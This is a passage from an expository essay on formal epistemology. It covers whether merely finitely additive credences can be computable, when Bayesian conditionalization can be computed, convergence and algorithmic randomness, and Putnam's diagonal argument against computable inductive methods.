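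One reply is that nobody can treat all numbers alike. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, quotes Colin Howson and Peter Urbach's claim that any process of selecting a number would favour the beginning of the sequence. He compares 1729 with a prime discovered in 2017 that has more than 23 million digits. It is hard to imagine a selection procedure that is as likely to produce that prime as to produce 1729.

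Betting provides another objection. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together guarantee her a loss. De Finetti himself had used Dutch books to argue that degrees of belief must be finitely additive. In his lottery, the agent gives ticket 1 probability 0, so she considers it fair to promise someone a dollar if ticket 1 wins and to charge nothing for the promise. The same holds for every other ticket. If she makes all these promises, she is certain to lose a dollar.

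De Finetti answered that only finite sets of bets count. A sum of fair bets is only approximately fair, and only when the stakes are small, and the finite axioms need no more than three bets at a time. He thought that assuming infinitely many fair bets add up to a fair bet would beg the question. Liu sees a double standard, because the same theories assume agents with unlimited powers of deduction but exclude infinite sets of bets as unrealistic.

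In 1962 Ernest Adams described an agent who loses in a similar way even though she expects a profit from every bet. In a version of Liu's presentation, the agent gives probability 1/2 to the lottery being fair and 1/2 to its being biased so that ticket n wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Her overall probability for ticket n is therefore 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. For each n, someone offers her a gamble that pays 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ dollars for certain but costs her 75 cents if ticket n wins. Its expected value is

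2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ − (3/4) · 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺³⁾,

which is positive, so she accepts. If she accepts all the gambles, the certain payments add up to 50 cents. Exactly one ticket wins, which costs her 75 cents, so she loses 25 cents whatever happens.

The probabilist Lester Dubins found a difficulty for the same agent that does not involve betting. If she learns that ticket 8 has won, she becomes certain that the lottery was biased, because this result had probability 0 if the lottery was fair and 2⁻⁸ if it was biased. Any other winning ticket would have the same effect. She therefore knows before the draw that the result will convince her that the lottery was biased, yet she gives probability 1/2 to its being fair. De Finetti regarded this as one of the surprises that people get used to when they pass from the finite to the infinite. Howson considers it an inconsistency. He proposes a rule weaker than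 countable additivity: if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, so does their conjunction. This rule excludes the fair lottery, in which "ticket n does not win" has probability 1 for every n, although one of these propositions must be false. He leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity as well.

Savage had mathematical reasons for siding with de Finetti. He wanted every set of states to have a probability. No countably additive probability is uniform over the integers, and he believed that none extends the ordinary notion of length to every set of real numbers between 0 and 1. Finitely additive probabilities can do both. He therefore thought it "a little better not to assume countable additivity as a postulate". Liu finds neither reason conclusive. Savage could hardly rely on uniform distributions, since he wrote that one might fairly call a postulate of equal division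 "flagrantly ad hoc". His claim about length depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts. In 1970 Robert Solovay described a model of set theory, with a weakened axiom of choice, in which every set of real numbers has a well-defined, countably additive length. Liu advises assigning probabilities only to the Borel events, where countable additivity causes no trouble, and weakening countable additivity only when there is a specific need.

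### Probabilities that nobody can write down

For many sets of tickets, the fair lottery has an obvious probability. The even tickets should get 1/2 and the multiples of 3 should get 1/3. The *density* of a set A is the limit, if there is one, of the proportion of the first n tickets that belong to A:

d(A) = lim (number of members of A up to n)/n.

Each ticket has density 0, and the set of all tickets has density 1. However, some sets have no density. For example, the numbers whose first decimal digit is 1 make up about 5/9 of the numbers below 2,000, 1/9 of those below 10,000, and 5/9 of those below 20,000, and the fraction never converges. Liu cites a proof that some finitely additive probability agrees with density wherever density exists and also assigns a probability to every other set. But the proof does not specify what those other probabilities are.

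De Finetti's own proof that such probabilities exist used his coherence theorem, which states that if no finite set of bets at an agent's prices guarantees her a loss, then some finitely additive probability on all sets of outcomes agrees with her prices. As Lopez-Wild reports, Michael Nielsen proved in 2020 that this theorem is equivalent to the Hahn–Banach theorem. The latter guarantees that a suitably bounded linear function on part of a space can be extended to the whole space, but gives no method for constructing the extension. In de Finetti's case, the linear function gives the agent's prices for the bets she has considered, and the extension gives prices for every other possible bet.

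Lopez-Wild takes this to suggest that merely finitely additive probabilities are poor models of agents with limited powers. He recognizes that it does not prove them uncomputable, because there could be another way to construct them.

The standard definition of a computable measure excludes the fair lottery, but that does not settle the matter either. The obvious approximations to the lottery are fair lotteries with n tickets, in which the probability of each ticket, 1/n, converges to 0 as it should when n grows. But a fair lottery with n tickets and one with 2n tickets are always 1/2 apart in the Prokhorov metric, since the first n tickets have probability 1 in one and 1/2 in the other. The approximations therefore do not converge to any measure. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a similar example, a sequence of probability measures under which the average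 value of each function on a fixed list converges to 0. The limit would have to be 0 everywhere, so it is not a probability measure. This shows that the lottery does not belong to the space of countably additive measures, which de Finetti would grant. An argument against him has to allow merely finitely additive functions at the start and then show that no machine can compute them.

### Lopez-Wild's argument

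Lopez-Wild treats a probability function as a function from events to real numbers. His argument has three premises.

First, a machine needs codes for events, and acceptable codes come from a *topology* on the events. A topology specifies which collections of events are *open*. Roughly, a collection is open if, whenever an event belongs to it, some finite part of the event's code is enough to confirm this.

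Second, every computable function is continuous with respect to that topology.

Third, a continuous probability function is countably additive. Countable additivity is equivalent to the condition that whenever events A₁ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ … have the union A, their probabilities P(Aₙ) converge to P(A). If the events Aₙ converge to A in the topology, a continuous P satisfies this condition.

It follows that no merely finitely additive probability function is computable. Lopez-Wild illustrates this with a machine for de Finetti's lottery, described here with simpler codes. Suppose a friend owns some of the tickets, perhaps infinitely many, and the machine has to compute the probability that she wins. Its input lists, for each ticket in turn, whether she owns it. If she owns them all, the probability is 1, so after reading that she owns the first m tickets, for some m, the machine must write a fraction of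 at least 3/4. However large m is, she may own no other tickets, in which case her probability of winning is 0 and the machine has already written a wrong answer that it can't erase.

With these codes, which list for every ticket whether it is in the set or out of it, the argument works for all merely finitely additive probabilities. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be disjoint sets of tickets with union A, and let Uₖ be the union of the first k of them. Suppose a machine computes P, and give it the list for A. It writes a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of P(A) after reading about tickets up to some number m. Each of these tickets that belongs to A belongs to one of the sets Aᵢ. So if k is large enough, Uₖ and A contain exactly the same tickets up to m, and the machine writes the same fraction for Uₖ. Hence P(A) and P(Uₖ) differ by at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ. By finite additivity,

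P(Uₖ) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₖ).

Since n can be as large as we like, these sums converge to P(A), so P is countably additive. An oracle for the halting problem would not help, as with any discontinuous function.

### The topology in the preprint

The 2024 preprint of *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* uses a different topology, and this creates a gap in the proof. Lopez-Wild generates his topology from *rays*. For each event A, the events that strictly contain A form one ray, and the events strictly contained in A form another. He calls this the order topology and defends it as the topology mathematicians most commonly use for ordered sets.

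In this topology, the growing sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, … do not converge to the set of all tickets. The only member of the ray of sets that strictly contain {2, 3, 4, …} is the set of all tickets, so none of the growing sets enters that ray. This contradicts Lopez-Wild's claim, in a footnote, that growing sets eventually enter every ray of this kind that contains their union. The lottery's jump from 0 to 1 at the full set is therefore compatible with continuity.

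The rays isolate every set of tickets, not just the full one. If A contains at least two tickets and omits at least two, removing either of two tickets from A gives two smaller sets, and adding either of two outside tickets gives two larger ones. Any set that strictly contains both smaller sets contains all of A, and any set strictly contained in both larger sets is contained in A, so only A meets all four conditions. The remaining cases are just as easy. Since there are uncountably many sets of tickets and each is isolated, the topology has no countable base, but the preprint's codes require one. Lopez-Wild argues that rays with finite or cofinite endpoints generate all the others. But the even numbers strictly contain the multiples of 4, so they belong to the ray above the multiples of 4, and his formula leaves them out because they do not contain any cofinite set.

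One repair is to use only the rays with finite or cofinite endpoints. The set of all tickets is still isolated, and a machine can recognize it because its code eventually includes a ray that contains only that set. The set of even tickets is not isolated, because any finite collection of these rays that all contain it also all contain the finite set {2, 4, …, 2k} for large enough k. The same holds for the odd tickets. In a fair lottery defined on all sets, the evens or the odds must have a probability of at least 1/2, while all finite sets have probability 0. The lottery is therefore discontinuous with these rays too, and no machine can compute it. The argument extends to every probability on all sets of tickets that is finitely but not countably additive, because the probabilities of the single tickets sum to less than 1 and at least part of the shortfall must fall on the evens or the odds.

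Lopez-Wild also considers the topology of order convergence. He states that it has more open sets than his own topology and infers that his result carries over. This does not follow, because adding open sets can make more functions continuous but never fewer. The result does hold for sets of tickets, however. There, order convergence means that each ticket is eventually always in or always out, which is the kind of convergence that in-or-out lists provide, so the proof in terms of lists applies. A version of the theorem based on this topology would avoid all these objections, as long as it covered only events that a machine receives as lists.

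### Events with finite descriptions

The theorem in the preprint is more general and covers any countably generated algebra of events, even one that is not a σ-algebra. The following counterexample does not come from Lopez-Wild or Liu, but one can check it in a few lines.

Call a set of tickets *ultimately periodic* if, from some number on, it repeats with a fixed period. The multiples of 3 are such a set, and so are the even numbers with 4 removed and 7 added. Each of these sets has a finite code with four parts:

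- a number m, after which the pattern begins
- a list of the members up to m
- the period p
- the remainders, on division by p, that members after m may have

These sets form an algebra. To find a complement, an algorithm keeps m and p and replaces each of the two lists with everything missing from that list. To find the union of two sets, it takes the larger m and a common period, then combines the lists.

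The density of an ultimately periodic set is the number of remainders in its code divided by the period p. For the multiples of 3, this is 1/3. The set of numbers divisible by 2 or 3 has period 6 and remainders 0, 2, 3 and 4, so its density is 4/6 = 2/3. An algorithm can therefore compute every probability exactly, which is more than computability requires. Two disjoint sets share no remainders over a common period, so their densities add. This computable probability function is finitely additive but not countably additive, because each single ticket has no remainders in its code and so gets probability 0, while the set of all tickets gets 1.

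The preprint's own codes for events don't rescue the theorem. On this algebra, the code of a set A lists rays, and each ray's endpoint is a periodic set that lies inside A or contains A. The density of the endpoint is thus a lower or an upper bound on the density of A. Removing one ticket from A, or adding one to it, leaves the density unchanged. So a lower bound and an upper bound that agree eventually appear in the list, and the machine can print their common value. (For the empty set and the full set, one of the two bounds is automatic.)

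The same density function is not computable from in-or-out lists, by the proof above. A machine can turn the finite code of a periodic set into a list, but it can't turn the list back into a finite code, because no finite part of the list shows that the pattern will continue. A friend who says "I own all the even tickets" tells you more than one who reads out her first million tickets, all of them even.

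However, a finite description of a set is not always enough to compute its probability. Suppose each set comes with a program that decides which tickets belong to it. For any program p, let Aₚ contain ticket n if p is still running after n steps. A program can decide whether ticket n is in Aₚ by running p for n steps. If p never halts, Aₚ contains every ticket and its probability in the fair lottery is 1. If p halts, Aₚ is finite and its probability is 0. An algorithm that computed the lottery's probabilities from such programs, even to within 1/4, would therefore solve the halting problem. The finite codes of periodic sets are enough because they show directly how a set behaves in the long run, which a membership program need not do.

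Whether an agent can compute a fair lottery therefore depends on the language in which she thinks about it. The ultimately periodic sets are exactly the sets definable with addition, the order of the numbers and ordinary logic. An agent whose propositions about the winning ticket use only this vocabulary can compute a fair lottery. If her vocabulary also includes multiplication, she can define Aₚ for every program p, and then no algorithm can compute her probabilities from her definitions.

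### Consequences for agents

Lopez-Wild argues from his theorem that an agent no more powerful than a Turing machine can't have coherent credences that are merely finitely additive. Since "ought" implies "can", he concludes that mere finite additivity is not a norm for such an agent. In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, he also calls countable additivity "the appropriate norm of rationality". The abstract of the 2026 version includes the theorem but not this claim.

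The conclusion holds for an agent who must be ready to price any set of tickets as someone reads it out. But people and computers usually receive propositions as finite sentences, such as "the winning number is even". Whether such an agent can give every ticket the same probability depends on which sentences she has to evaluate, so her computational limits alone do not commit her to countable additivity.

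For some collections of events, such as the simple events about an infinite series of coin tosses, every finitely additive probability is also countably additive. This is because no simple event is the union of infinitely many non-empty, disjoint simple events, since finitely many of them would have to cover it. Finite and countable additivity differ only when the agent extends her probabilities to events like "a head eventually comes up".

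Computability also does not protect an agent from the losses that countable additivity would prevent. Adams's agent averages a fair lottery with one in which ticket n wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ. An algorithm can compute both probabilities exactly on the periodic sets, the second by summing geometric series. The even tickets have probabilities 1/2 and 1/3 in the two lotteries, so her probability for them is 5/12. Her credences are computable, but she loses 25 cents if she accepts all of Adams's gambles. Someone who wants to exclude such credences has to argue from the infinite set of bets, from Dubins's example or from Howson's rule about conjunctions.

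## Updating computable credences on evidence

An agent's credences change when she learns something. The usual rule for changing them is *conditionalization*: when she learns that event A has occurred, her new probability for any event B should be her old *conditional probability* of B given A,

P(B | A) = P(A ∩ B)/P(A).

Lopez-Wild, in *Testing for Priors*, lists this rule as one of two norms that almost all Bayesians accept, along with the norm that credences should form a probability measure. A natural question is whether an agent with computable credences can also compute how she should update them.

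### Evidence with positive probability

The earlier agent gives probability 1/4 to a coin being fair and 3/4 to it landing heads a third of the time. She gives probability 7/48 to the first two tosses both landing heads, so after she sees the first land heads, her probability that the second will too rises from 3/8 to (7/48) ÷ (3/8) = 7/18.

When the two probabilities are not fractions, an algorithm has to divide approximations, and a small error in a tiny denominator can cause a large error in the quotient. So the algorithm first looks for a positive lower bound on P(A) by running the usual comparison test on 0 and P(A). The test stops at the first m for which the approximation of P(A) to within 2⁻ᵐ is greater than 2 · 2⁻ᵐ, which shows that P(A) > 2⁻ᵐ. To find P(B | A) to within 2⁻ⁿ, the algorithm then approximates P(A ∩ B) and P(A) to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁺²⁾ and divides the first by the second.

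If P(A) is positive, the search ends. If P(A) is 0, it runs forever, as the test always does for equal numbers. No algorithm can detect every such case in advance, even for one agent and simple events. Suppose the agent considers the tosses fair until the first head. If that head comes after k tails, she gives the next toss probability a(pₖ) of landing heads. Here a(p) is again 2⁻ᵗ if program p halts after exactly t steps and 0 if it never halts. Her measure is computable. But the event "k tails, then two heads" has positive probability exactly when pₖ halts, so an algorithm that recognized the events of probability 0 could list the programs that never halt, which no algorithm can do.

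Returning a default value such as 1/2 in the undefined cases does not help either. Suppose that after k tails and two heads she is certain that the next toss will land heads if pₖ printed 1, and tails if it printed anything else. Suppose also that some algorithm always returns a number for this conditional probability, and that the number is within 1/4 of the truth whenever the evidence has positive probability. We could then write a program that finds its own number k, runs the algorithm on k, and prints 1 if the result is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This program halts, so the evidence has positive probability, but the algorithm's answer is off by at least 1/2.

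An agent can avoid the problem by giving every finite string of tosses a positive probability, as the agent with the two hypotheses does. The search then always ends. Her new credences again form a computable measure, so she can update as often as she likes.

The evidence must also have a computable probability. Ackerman and colleagues state the rule for almost decidable events of positive probability. It can fail for other events, such as E, the event that the first head comes at toss n + 1 for some n in K. If an agent who considers the coin fair learns only that E occurred, then for each n in K, her new probability that the first head came at toss n + 1 should be 2⁻ⁿ/s, which is not computable because s is not.

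### Exact measurements

Many quantities in science vary continuously. If an agent's distribution over a rod's length is uniform between 0 and 1 metre, each exact length has probability 0, so conditional probability given an exact length would be 0/0.

Statisticians usually avoid this problem by using densities. Suppose half the rods in a workshop come from machine A, which produces all lengths evenly, and half from machine B, which favours long rods. The density of lengths is 1 for machine A and 2x for machine B. The area under each curve over an interval is the probability that a rod from that machine has a length in the interval. Bayes' rule for densities then gives a probability of 2x/(1 + 2x) that a rod of length x came from machine B. For a length of 0.75 metres, this is 0.6.

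Andrey Kolmogorov's general definition, from 1933, does not need densities. Let X be the measured quantity and Y the unknown that the agent wants to learn about. A *conditional distribution* of Y given X assigns to each possible value x a probability measure κ(x, ·) over the values of Y, such that

P(X ∈ A and Y ∈ B) = ∫_A κ(x, B) dP_X(x)

for all events A and B, where P_X is the distribution of X. In words, if we average the conditional probabilities of B over the lengths in A, weighted by how probable those lengths are, we must recover the joint probability.

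The equation still holds if we change κ at a set of lengths with total probability 0, so it doesn't fix the answer at any single length of probability 0. Someone who has measured a length wants the answer at that length. However, Ackerman and colleagues point out that two versions of κ must agree at x if both are continuous there and every interval around x has positive probability.

Some conditional distributions have no continuous version. In an example from the same paper, someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. If it lands heads, the tosser picks a fraction between 0 and 1 from a fixed list, taking the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. If it lands tails, the tosser picks a real number between 0 and 1 uniformly. An agent who sees the exact number should be certain of heads if it is a fraction and of tails if it is irrational. Since every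 interval contains both kinds of number, her posterior (her probability after the evidence) jumps everywhere, and no machine can compute it, with or without an oracle. She can still make her probability of a mistake as small as she likes by answering "heads" only within narrow enough intervals around enough of the first fractions on the list.

### A posterior that no algorithm computes

The main theorem of Ackerman and colleagues, first circulated in 2010 and published in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2019, covers cases without such jumps. They proved that two quantities between 0 and 1 can have a computable joint distribution and a conditional distribution of one given the other that is continuous on a set of probability 1 but not computable on any set of probability 1.

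The construction encodes the halting problem in the digits of a real number. The programs are numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and someone picks program n with probability (4/5) · 5⁻ⁿ. She then makes a rod whose length X, in metres, has random binary digits. If the program never halts, every digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it halts after k steps, digit k + 1 is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, and the other digits are still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

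The joint distribution of program and length is computable, because running the program for m steps is enough to find the distribution of the first m digits. But an agent who learns the exact length and wants to know which program produced it has a much harder problem. Given a program that never halts, the density of X is 1 everywhere. Given one that halts after k steps, it is 4/3 at lengths whose digit k + 1 is 0 and 2/3 at the others. By Bayes' rule,

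P(n | x) = p(x | n)P(n)/D(x), where D(x) = p(x | 0)P(0) + p(x | 1)P(1) + …

Suppose the rod is exactly a third of a metre long, and let program j be one that obviously loops forever. Its density is 1, so the agent's posterior for it is P(j)/D(1/3). If she could compute this number, she could compute D(1/3), and hence also

(15/4) · D(1/3) = d₀ + d₁/5 + d₂/25 + …, where dₙ = 3p(1/3 | n).

Each dₙ is 2, 3 or 4, and it is 3 exactly when program n never halts. The sum is therefore a number in base 5, and finding its digits would solve the halting problem. The sum lies between 2.5 and 3 if d₀ is 2, between 3.5 and 4 if d₀ is 3, and between 4.5 and 5 if d₀ is 4, so we can find d₀ from a rough approximation of the sum. We can then subtract d₀, multiply by 5 and find d₁ in the same way, and so on for the remaining digits. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, the posterior is not computable.

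A single length has probability 0, so this argument doesn't rule out an algorithm that works for nearly all the others. Ackerman and colleagues prove that no algorithm computes the posterior on any set of lengths whose total probability is above 5/6. Approximations that are good on average are also impossible here, although they were possible for the fractions. An oracle for the halting problem would be enough to compute the posterior.

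The posterior can remain uncomputable even when the sudden changes in density from 4/3 to 2/3 are smoothed out. In a second construction, the densities are infinitely differentiable and the posterior is continuous at every length, but the posterior is not computable on any set of probability above 11/12.

A program that takes joint distributions as input does even worse. No finite approximation to a joint distribution rules out any posterior at a given x, because we can always add a tiny probability at exactly x and pair it with any posterior we like. Suppose a program accepts codes of joint distributions, including all codes of distributions on finitely many points with rational probabilities, and never prints a false statement about a posterior. Ackerman and colleagues prove that, for any computable distribution and any computable x, there is a code of that distribution for which the program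 prints nothing informative about the posterior at x. They were motivated by *probabilistic programming*, in which a user writes a model as a program that generates random data and the system is meant to do the inference. The theorem implies that no system can do this for every computable model.

### When an algorithm exists

Ackerman and colleagues also give conditions under which conditioning is computable. In the simplest case, the evidence is discrete. If each possible observation has positive probability, and an algorithm can tell the observations apart by assigning each a different whole number, then one algorithm computes the posterior for all of them. It can use *rejection sampling*, which means simulating the whole situation repeatedly until a run produces the observed evidence, and keeping only that run. If the evidence has probability 1/1000, this takes a thousand runs on average.

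Updating on evidence can be computable but infeasible, even when everything is finite. For example, a random string of n bits can be encrypted with a one-way function, which is easy to apply but hard to reverse. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can then sample from the conditional distribution of the string given its encrypted version.

For continuous evidence, Bayes' rule works if the density p(x | y) of the evidence x given the hypothesis y is positive, bounded and computable as a function of x and y. In the rod example, the density is always positive and never exceeds 4/3, but it is not computable, because no algorithm can find p(1/3 | n) for every program n.

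Measurement error can repair this. Let the reading be the true length plus an error, and suppose that

- the error is independent of the true length and of whatever else the agent wants to learn about
- the error has a density that is bounded and computable.

Then an algorithm can compute her posterior from the reading, even if no algorithm could compute it from the true length. If the density is also positive everywhere, as it is for a normal distribution, the algorithm works for every reading. If the density is 0 in places, some readings may make the denominator in Bayes' rule 0, but those readings have total probability 0.

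An error helps with the rod because it obscures the later digits of the length. If program n halts after a million steps, it affects only digit 1,000,001, which is negligible compared with an error of a tenth of a millimetre. So once the agent has run a program for long enough, whether the program halts later no longer matters to her.

The error's density must be computable, which a computable distribution does not guarantee. The density is computable if the distribution function (the probability that the error is at most x) is computable and twice continuously differentiable, but the density must also be bounded.

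The agent also cannot always treat a small error as if it were no error. As the error shrinks, her posterior approaches the one for the exact length. But no algorithm can take a desired accuracy and find an error small enough to achieve it, since the exact posterior would then be computable.

### Can a computable agent conditionalize?

If "ought" implies "can", the theorem suggests that conditionalization is not a norm for computable agents who receive exact real numbers as evidence and whose joint credences can be as awkward as those about the rod. It does not support this conclusion for other computable agents.

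A defender of the norm can reply that nobody receives such evidence. A ruler marked in millimetres shows which of a thousand intervals the length falls in. As long as each interval has positive probability and its endpoints have probability 0, the agent can compute her posterior. If she thinks of her instrument as noisy, she can use the result about measurement error. She doesn't have to choose a small enough error, because she uses her instrument's actual error.

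The rod example supports the defender's view. Suppose the agent learns the digits of the rod's length one at a time. After m digits, she can compute her posterior by running each program for m steps and treating those still running as never halting. She only has to run finitely many programs, because the later ones have a small total probability. She can therefore conditionalize perfectly at every stage. Her credences converge to the uncomputable posterior, and she lacks only a way to compute how close they are to it.

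However, conditioning on finite evidence does not always give computable credences. For example, conditioning on the short sentence "The ticket on E paid a dollar" requires the number s. The defender can say that the agent would normally learn something more specific, such as that the first head came at toss 8. The agent can also condition on being told that the ticket paid, provided that her probability for being told this is computable. In that case, she cannot have been certain beforehand that she would be told this if and only if it was true. So a computable agent can follow the norm if she has computable credences about the evidence she might receive and gives positive probability to the evidence she does receive. Exact continuous evidence requires a further condition, such as a suitable density.

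### Convergence to the truth

Bayesians often defend conditionalization by its long-run results. Lévy's Upward Theorem implies that, as an agent observes more tosses, her credence in any event about the tosses will, with probability 1, converge to 1 if the event occurs and to 0 if it does not. The theorem does not identify the sequences on which this happens. As Huttegger and colleagues recount, Hermann Weyl complained as early as 1916 that such results give too little information about which cases they cover.

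For computable agents, the theory of *algorithmic randomness* supplies an answer. A random sequence should have no exceptional property. If we counted every property of probability 0 as exceptional, no sequence of fair tosses would be random, because, as Zaffora Blando explains, each sequence has the property of being that very sequence. The theory therefore considers only properties that an algorithm can test for. A *Schnorr test* for a computable measure P is a list of c.e. open events U₁, U₂, U₃, …, produced by one algorithm, such that P(Uₙ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ and the numbers P(Uₙ) are computable, uniformly in n. An outcome fails the test if it belongs to every Uₙ, and it is *Schnorr random* relative to P if it fails no Schnorr test for P.

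For a fair coin, the alternating sequence HTHTHT… is not random, because it fails the test in which Uₙ is the event that the first n tosses alternate this way. Any other sequence that an algorithm can print fails a similar test. There are only countably many tests, and each excludes a set of probability 0, so the random sequences together have probability 1. A related notion, *Martin-Löf randomness*, drops the requirement that P(Uₙ) be computable. This allows more tests, so fewer sequences pass them all.

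Whether a sequence is random depends on the measure. The all-tails sequence is not random for a fair coin, but it is random for the agent who suspects that her coin has tails on both sides. She gives the sequence probability 1/2, so no event to which she gives probability 1/4 or less can contain it.

The 2024 paper by Huttegger and colleagues links randomness with convergence to the truth on computable Polish spaces in general. The relevant notion of randomness depends on the kind of quantity the agent is estimating. The paper also shows when there is a computable *rate of convergence*, a function that takes any ε > 0 and returns a number of observations after which the estimate stays within ε of the truth.

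A later result applies to the familiar problem of learning a coin's bias. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, prove a theorem with the following special case:

Suppose an agent's prior credences about a coin's bias are given by a computable probability measure p on the interval from 0 to 1, and the true bias θ is Schnorr random relative to p. Let U be any c.e. open set of biases for which p(U) is computable. As the agent updates on more tosses of the coin, then with probability 1 over the tosses, her posterior probability for U converges to 1 if θ is in U and to 0 if it is not.

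By the theorem, her posterior converges to the truth in this sense whenever the bias and the sequence of tosses, taken as a pair, are Schnorr random relative to her joint credences about both. The general version covers other models in which computable estimates from finite samples converge to the unknown parameter much as relative frequencies converge to the bias.

The condition on θ is needed. Suppose the agent's prior is uniform and the coin is exactly fair. A bias of 1/2 is a computable number with prior probability 0, so it is not random relative to her prior. Let U contain every bias except 1/2. She starts out certain that the bias is in U, and no finite number of tosses can change this. Her credences concentrate around 1/2, which is what statisticians usually mean by consistency, but she never comes to believe that the coin is exactly fair. The agent who began with probability 1/4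 for a fair coin does learn that it is fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, her credence that the coin is fair is about 99%.

With more complicated hypotheses, even the ordinary kind of convergence can fail. Suppose each observation is a whole number, and the agent has to learn its probability distribution. In the 1960s David Freedman showed that, in a topological sense, most pairs of a prior and a true distribution lead to failure. Huttegger and colleagues prove a computable version, so a computable agent may fail to learn a computable truth. They show that arbitrarily close to any pair of a prior and a true distribution, there is a computable pair for which the theorem's kind of convergence fails. An agent with that computable prior does still converge for every distribution that is Schnorr random relative to the prior.

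*Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando 2025) uses the link between convergence and randomness to answer those who doubt that convergence theorems matter philosophically. The link does make the exceptions to convergence less mysterious, because each has a regularity that an algorithm can test for. But they are exceptions relative to the agent's own prior, and someone with a different prior may think that one of them is quite likely to be the truth.

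### Agreement between agents

Another question is whether shared evidence will bring two agents with different priors into agreement. Let μ and ν be their priors for a sequence of tosses. Zaffora Blando uses a demanding definition of agreement, due to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The prior ν *merges* with μ if, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between the agents' posterior probabilities, taken over all events, tends to 0 as they observe more tosses. These events include ones that no finite number of tosses can settle.

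Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that ν merges with μ if every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ν. In 1994 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse. An agent who is certain that the coin is fair can expect the agent who gives this probability 1/4 to come to agree, because the second agent's credences merge with the first's. The second cannot expect the same of the first, who has ruled out the biased coin.

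Suppose the second agent is instead certain that the coin lands heads a third of the time. Both agents consider every finite string of tosses possible, so neither ever sees anything she had ruled out. However many tosses they both observe, one remains certain that the proportion of heads tends to 1/2, and the other that it tends to 1/3.

Zaffora Blando proves that, for computable priors, ν merges with μ if every sequence that is random relative to μ is also random relative to ν. This holds for all the main notions of randomness, including Schnorr's and Martin-Löf's, except *weak 1-randomness*, which requires only that a sequence belong to every c.e. open event of probability 1. She interprets the condition as a shared expectation about large-scale regularities in the data, such as the long-run proportion of heads. By Kalai and Lehrer's converse, her theorem applies only to pairs of priors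 that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem already covers. It is useful because it describes what two computable agents must have in common before they see any evidence.

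## What no computable credence function can do

The convergence theorems for computable priors allow exceptions, provided that the agent gives them probability 0. Some philosophers have stronger requirements: that an agent can learn any pattern an algorithm could generate, that she is certain of every theorem of arithmetic, or that her credences defer to the objective chances, whatever those turn out to be. No computable credence function meets either of the first two requirements, and on several accounts of chance none meets the third.

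### Putnam's diagonal argument

Suppose an agent sees an infinite sequence of coin flips one at a time, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. She *learns* the sequence if her credence in the bit that actually comes next converges to 1. In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable credence function learns every computable sequence. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define by a formal rule how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. In his paper, reprinted as *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* (1979), Putnam argues that no such definition can achieve what a reasonably good judge might achieve without one.

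*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes Putnam's proof as somewhat involved, but a few lines are enough. Suppose the agent's credences are computable and give every finite string a positive probability. (If she gives some string probability 0, she has already ruled out every computable sequence that begins with it.) We build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we approximate her credence that the next bit is 1 to within 1/8. If the approximation is at most 1/2, we make the next bit a 1, and otherwise we make it a 0. Her credence in the actual bit is therefore never more than 5/8, so she never learns the sequence. But the sequence is computable, because we have described an algorithm for it.

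The margin of 1/8 is there because no algorithm can always tell whether a computable number exceeds 1/2. *Unprincipled* (Belot 2024) avoids this problem by instead comparing credences with a computable cut-off that none of them equals.

Laplace's *rule of succession* is a simple example. After n bits, of which k were 1s, the agent's credence that the next bit is 1 is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

These credences are fractions, so we can compare them with 1/2 exactly. The construction begins as follows:

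| Bits so far | Credence in 1 | Next bit | Credence in that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

The bits keep alternating forever. Whenever the agent has seen equally many 1s and 0s, her credence in a 1 is 1/2 and a 1 follows. Whenever she has seen an extra 1, she leans slightly towards another 1, and a 0 follows. The pattern is easy to notice, but after a million bits her predictions are still no better than guesses. Her probability for the first four bits was 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/2 · 2/5 = 1/30, which is lower than the 1/16 assigned by someone who treats every bit as a fair coin toss.

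In general, the agent's probability for the first n bits of the sequence built against her is at most (5/8)ⁿ, so she gives the whole sequence probability 0. Every computable measure therefore gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. But an agent learns any sequence she gives a positive probability c. Her probabilities for its longer and longer initial strings fall towards c. Her credence in the next bit is the ratio of each of these probabilities to the one before, so it approaches 1.

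Laplace's agent can learn the alternating sequence by putting half her credence on it and distributing the other half as before. After the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, her credence that they will alternate forever is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/60) = 30/31. But her new credences are computable too, so the construction yields another computable sequence that she doesn't learn.

She can make infinitely many such repairs at once if one program generates all the sequences she adds. Belot explains that some machine that guesses each next bit outright can learn all the sequences in a set if and only if the set is part of a *uniformly computable* one, which means that a single program takes i and n and returns bit n of the ith sequence. The sequences that programs can print in polynomial time form such a set, so a computable agent can learn all of them. There is no best machine, however, because any learnable set is still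 learnable after we add finitely many computable sequences. Belot also cites a theorem of Adleman and Blum that an oracle makes it possible to learn every computable sequence exactly when it lets a machine compute some function that grows faster than every computable function. An ordinary machine cannot compute such a function, but computing one is strictly easier than solving the halting problem.

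### Solomonoff's universal mixture

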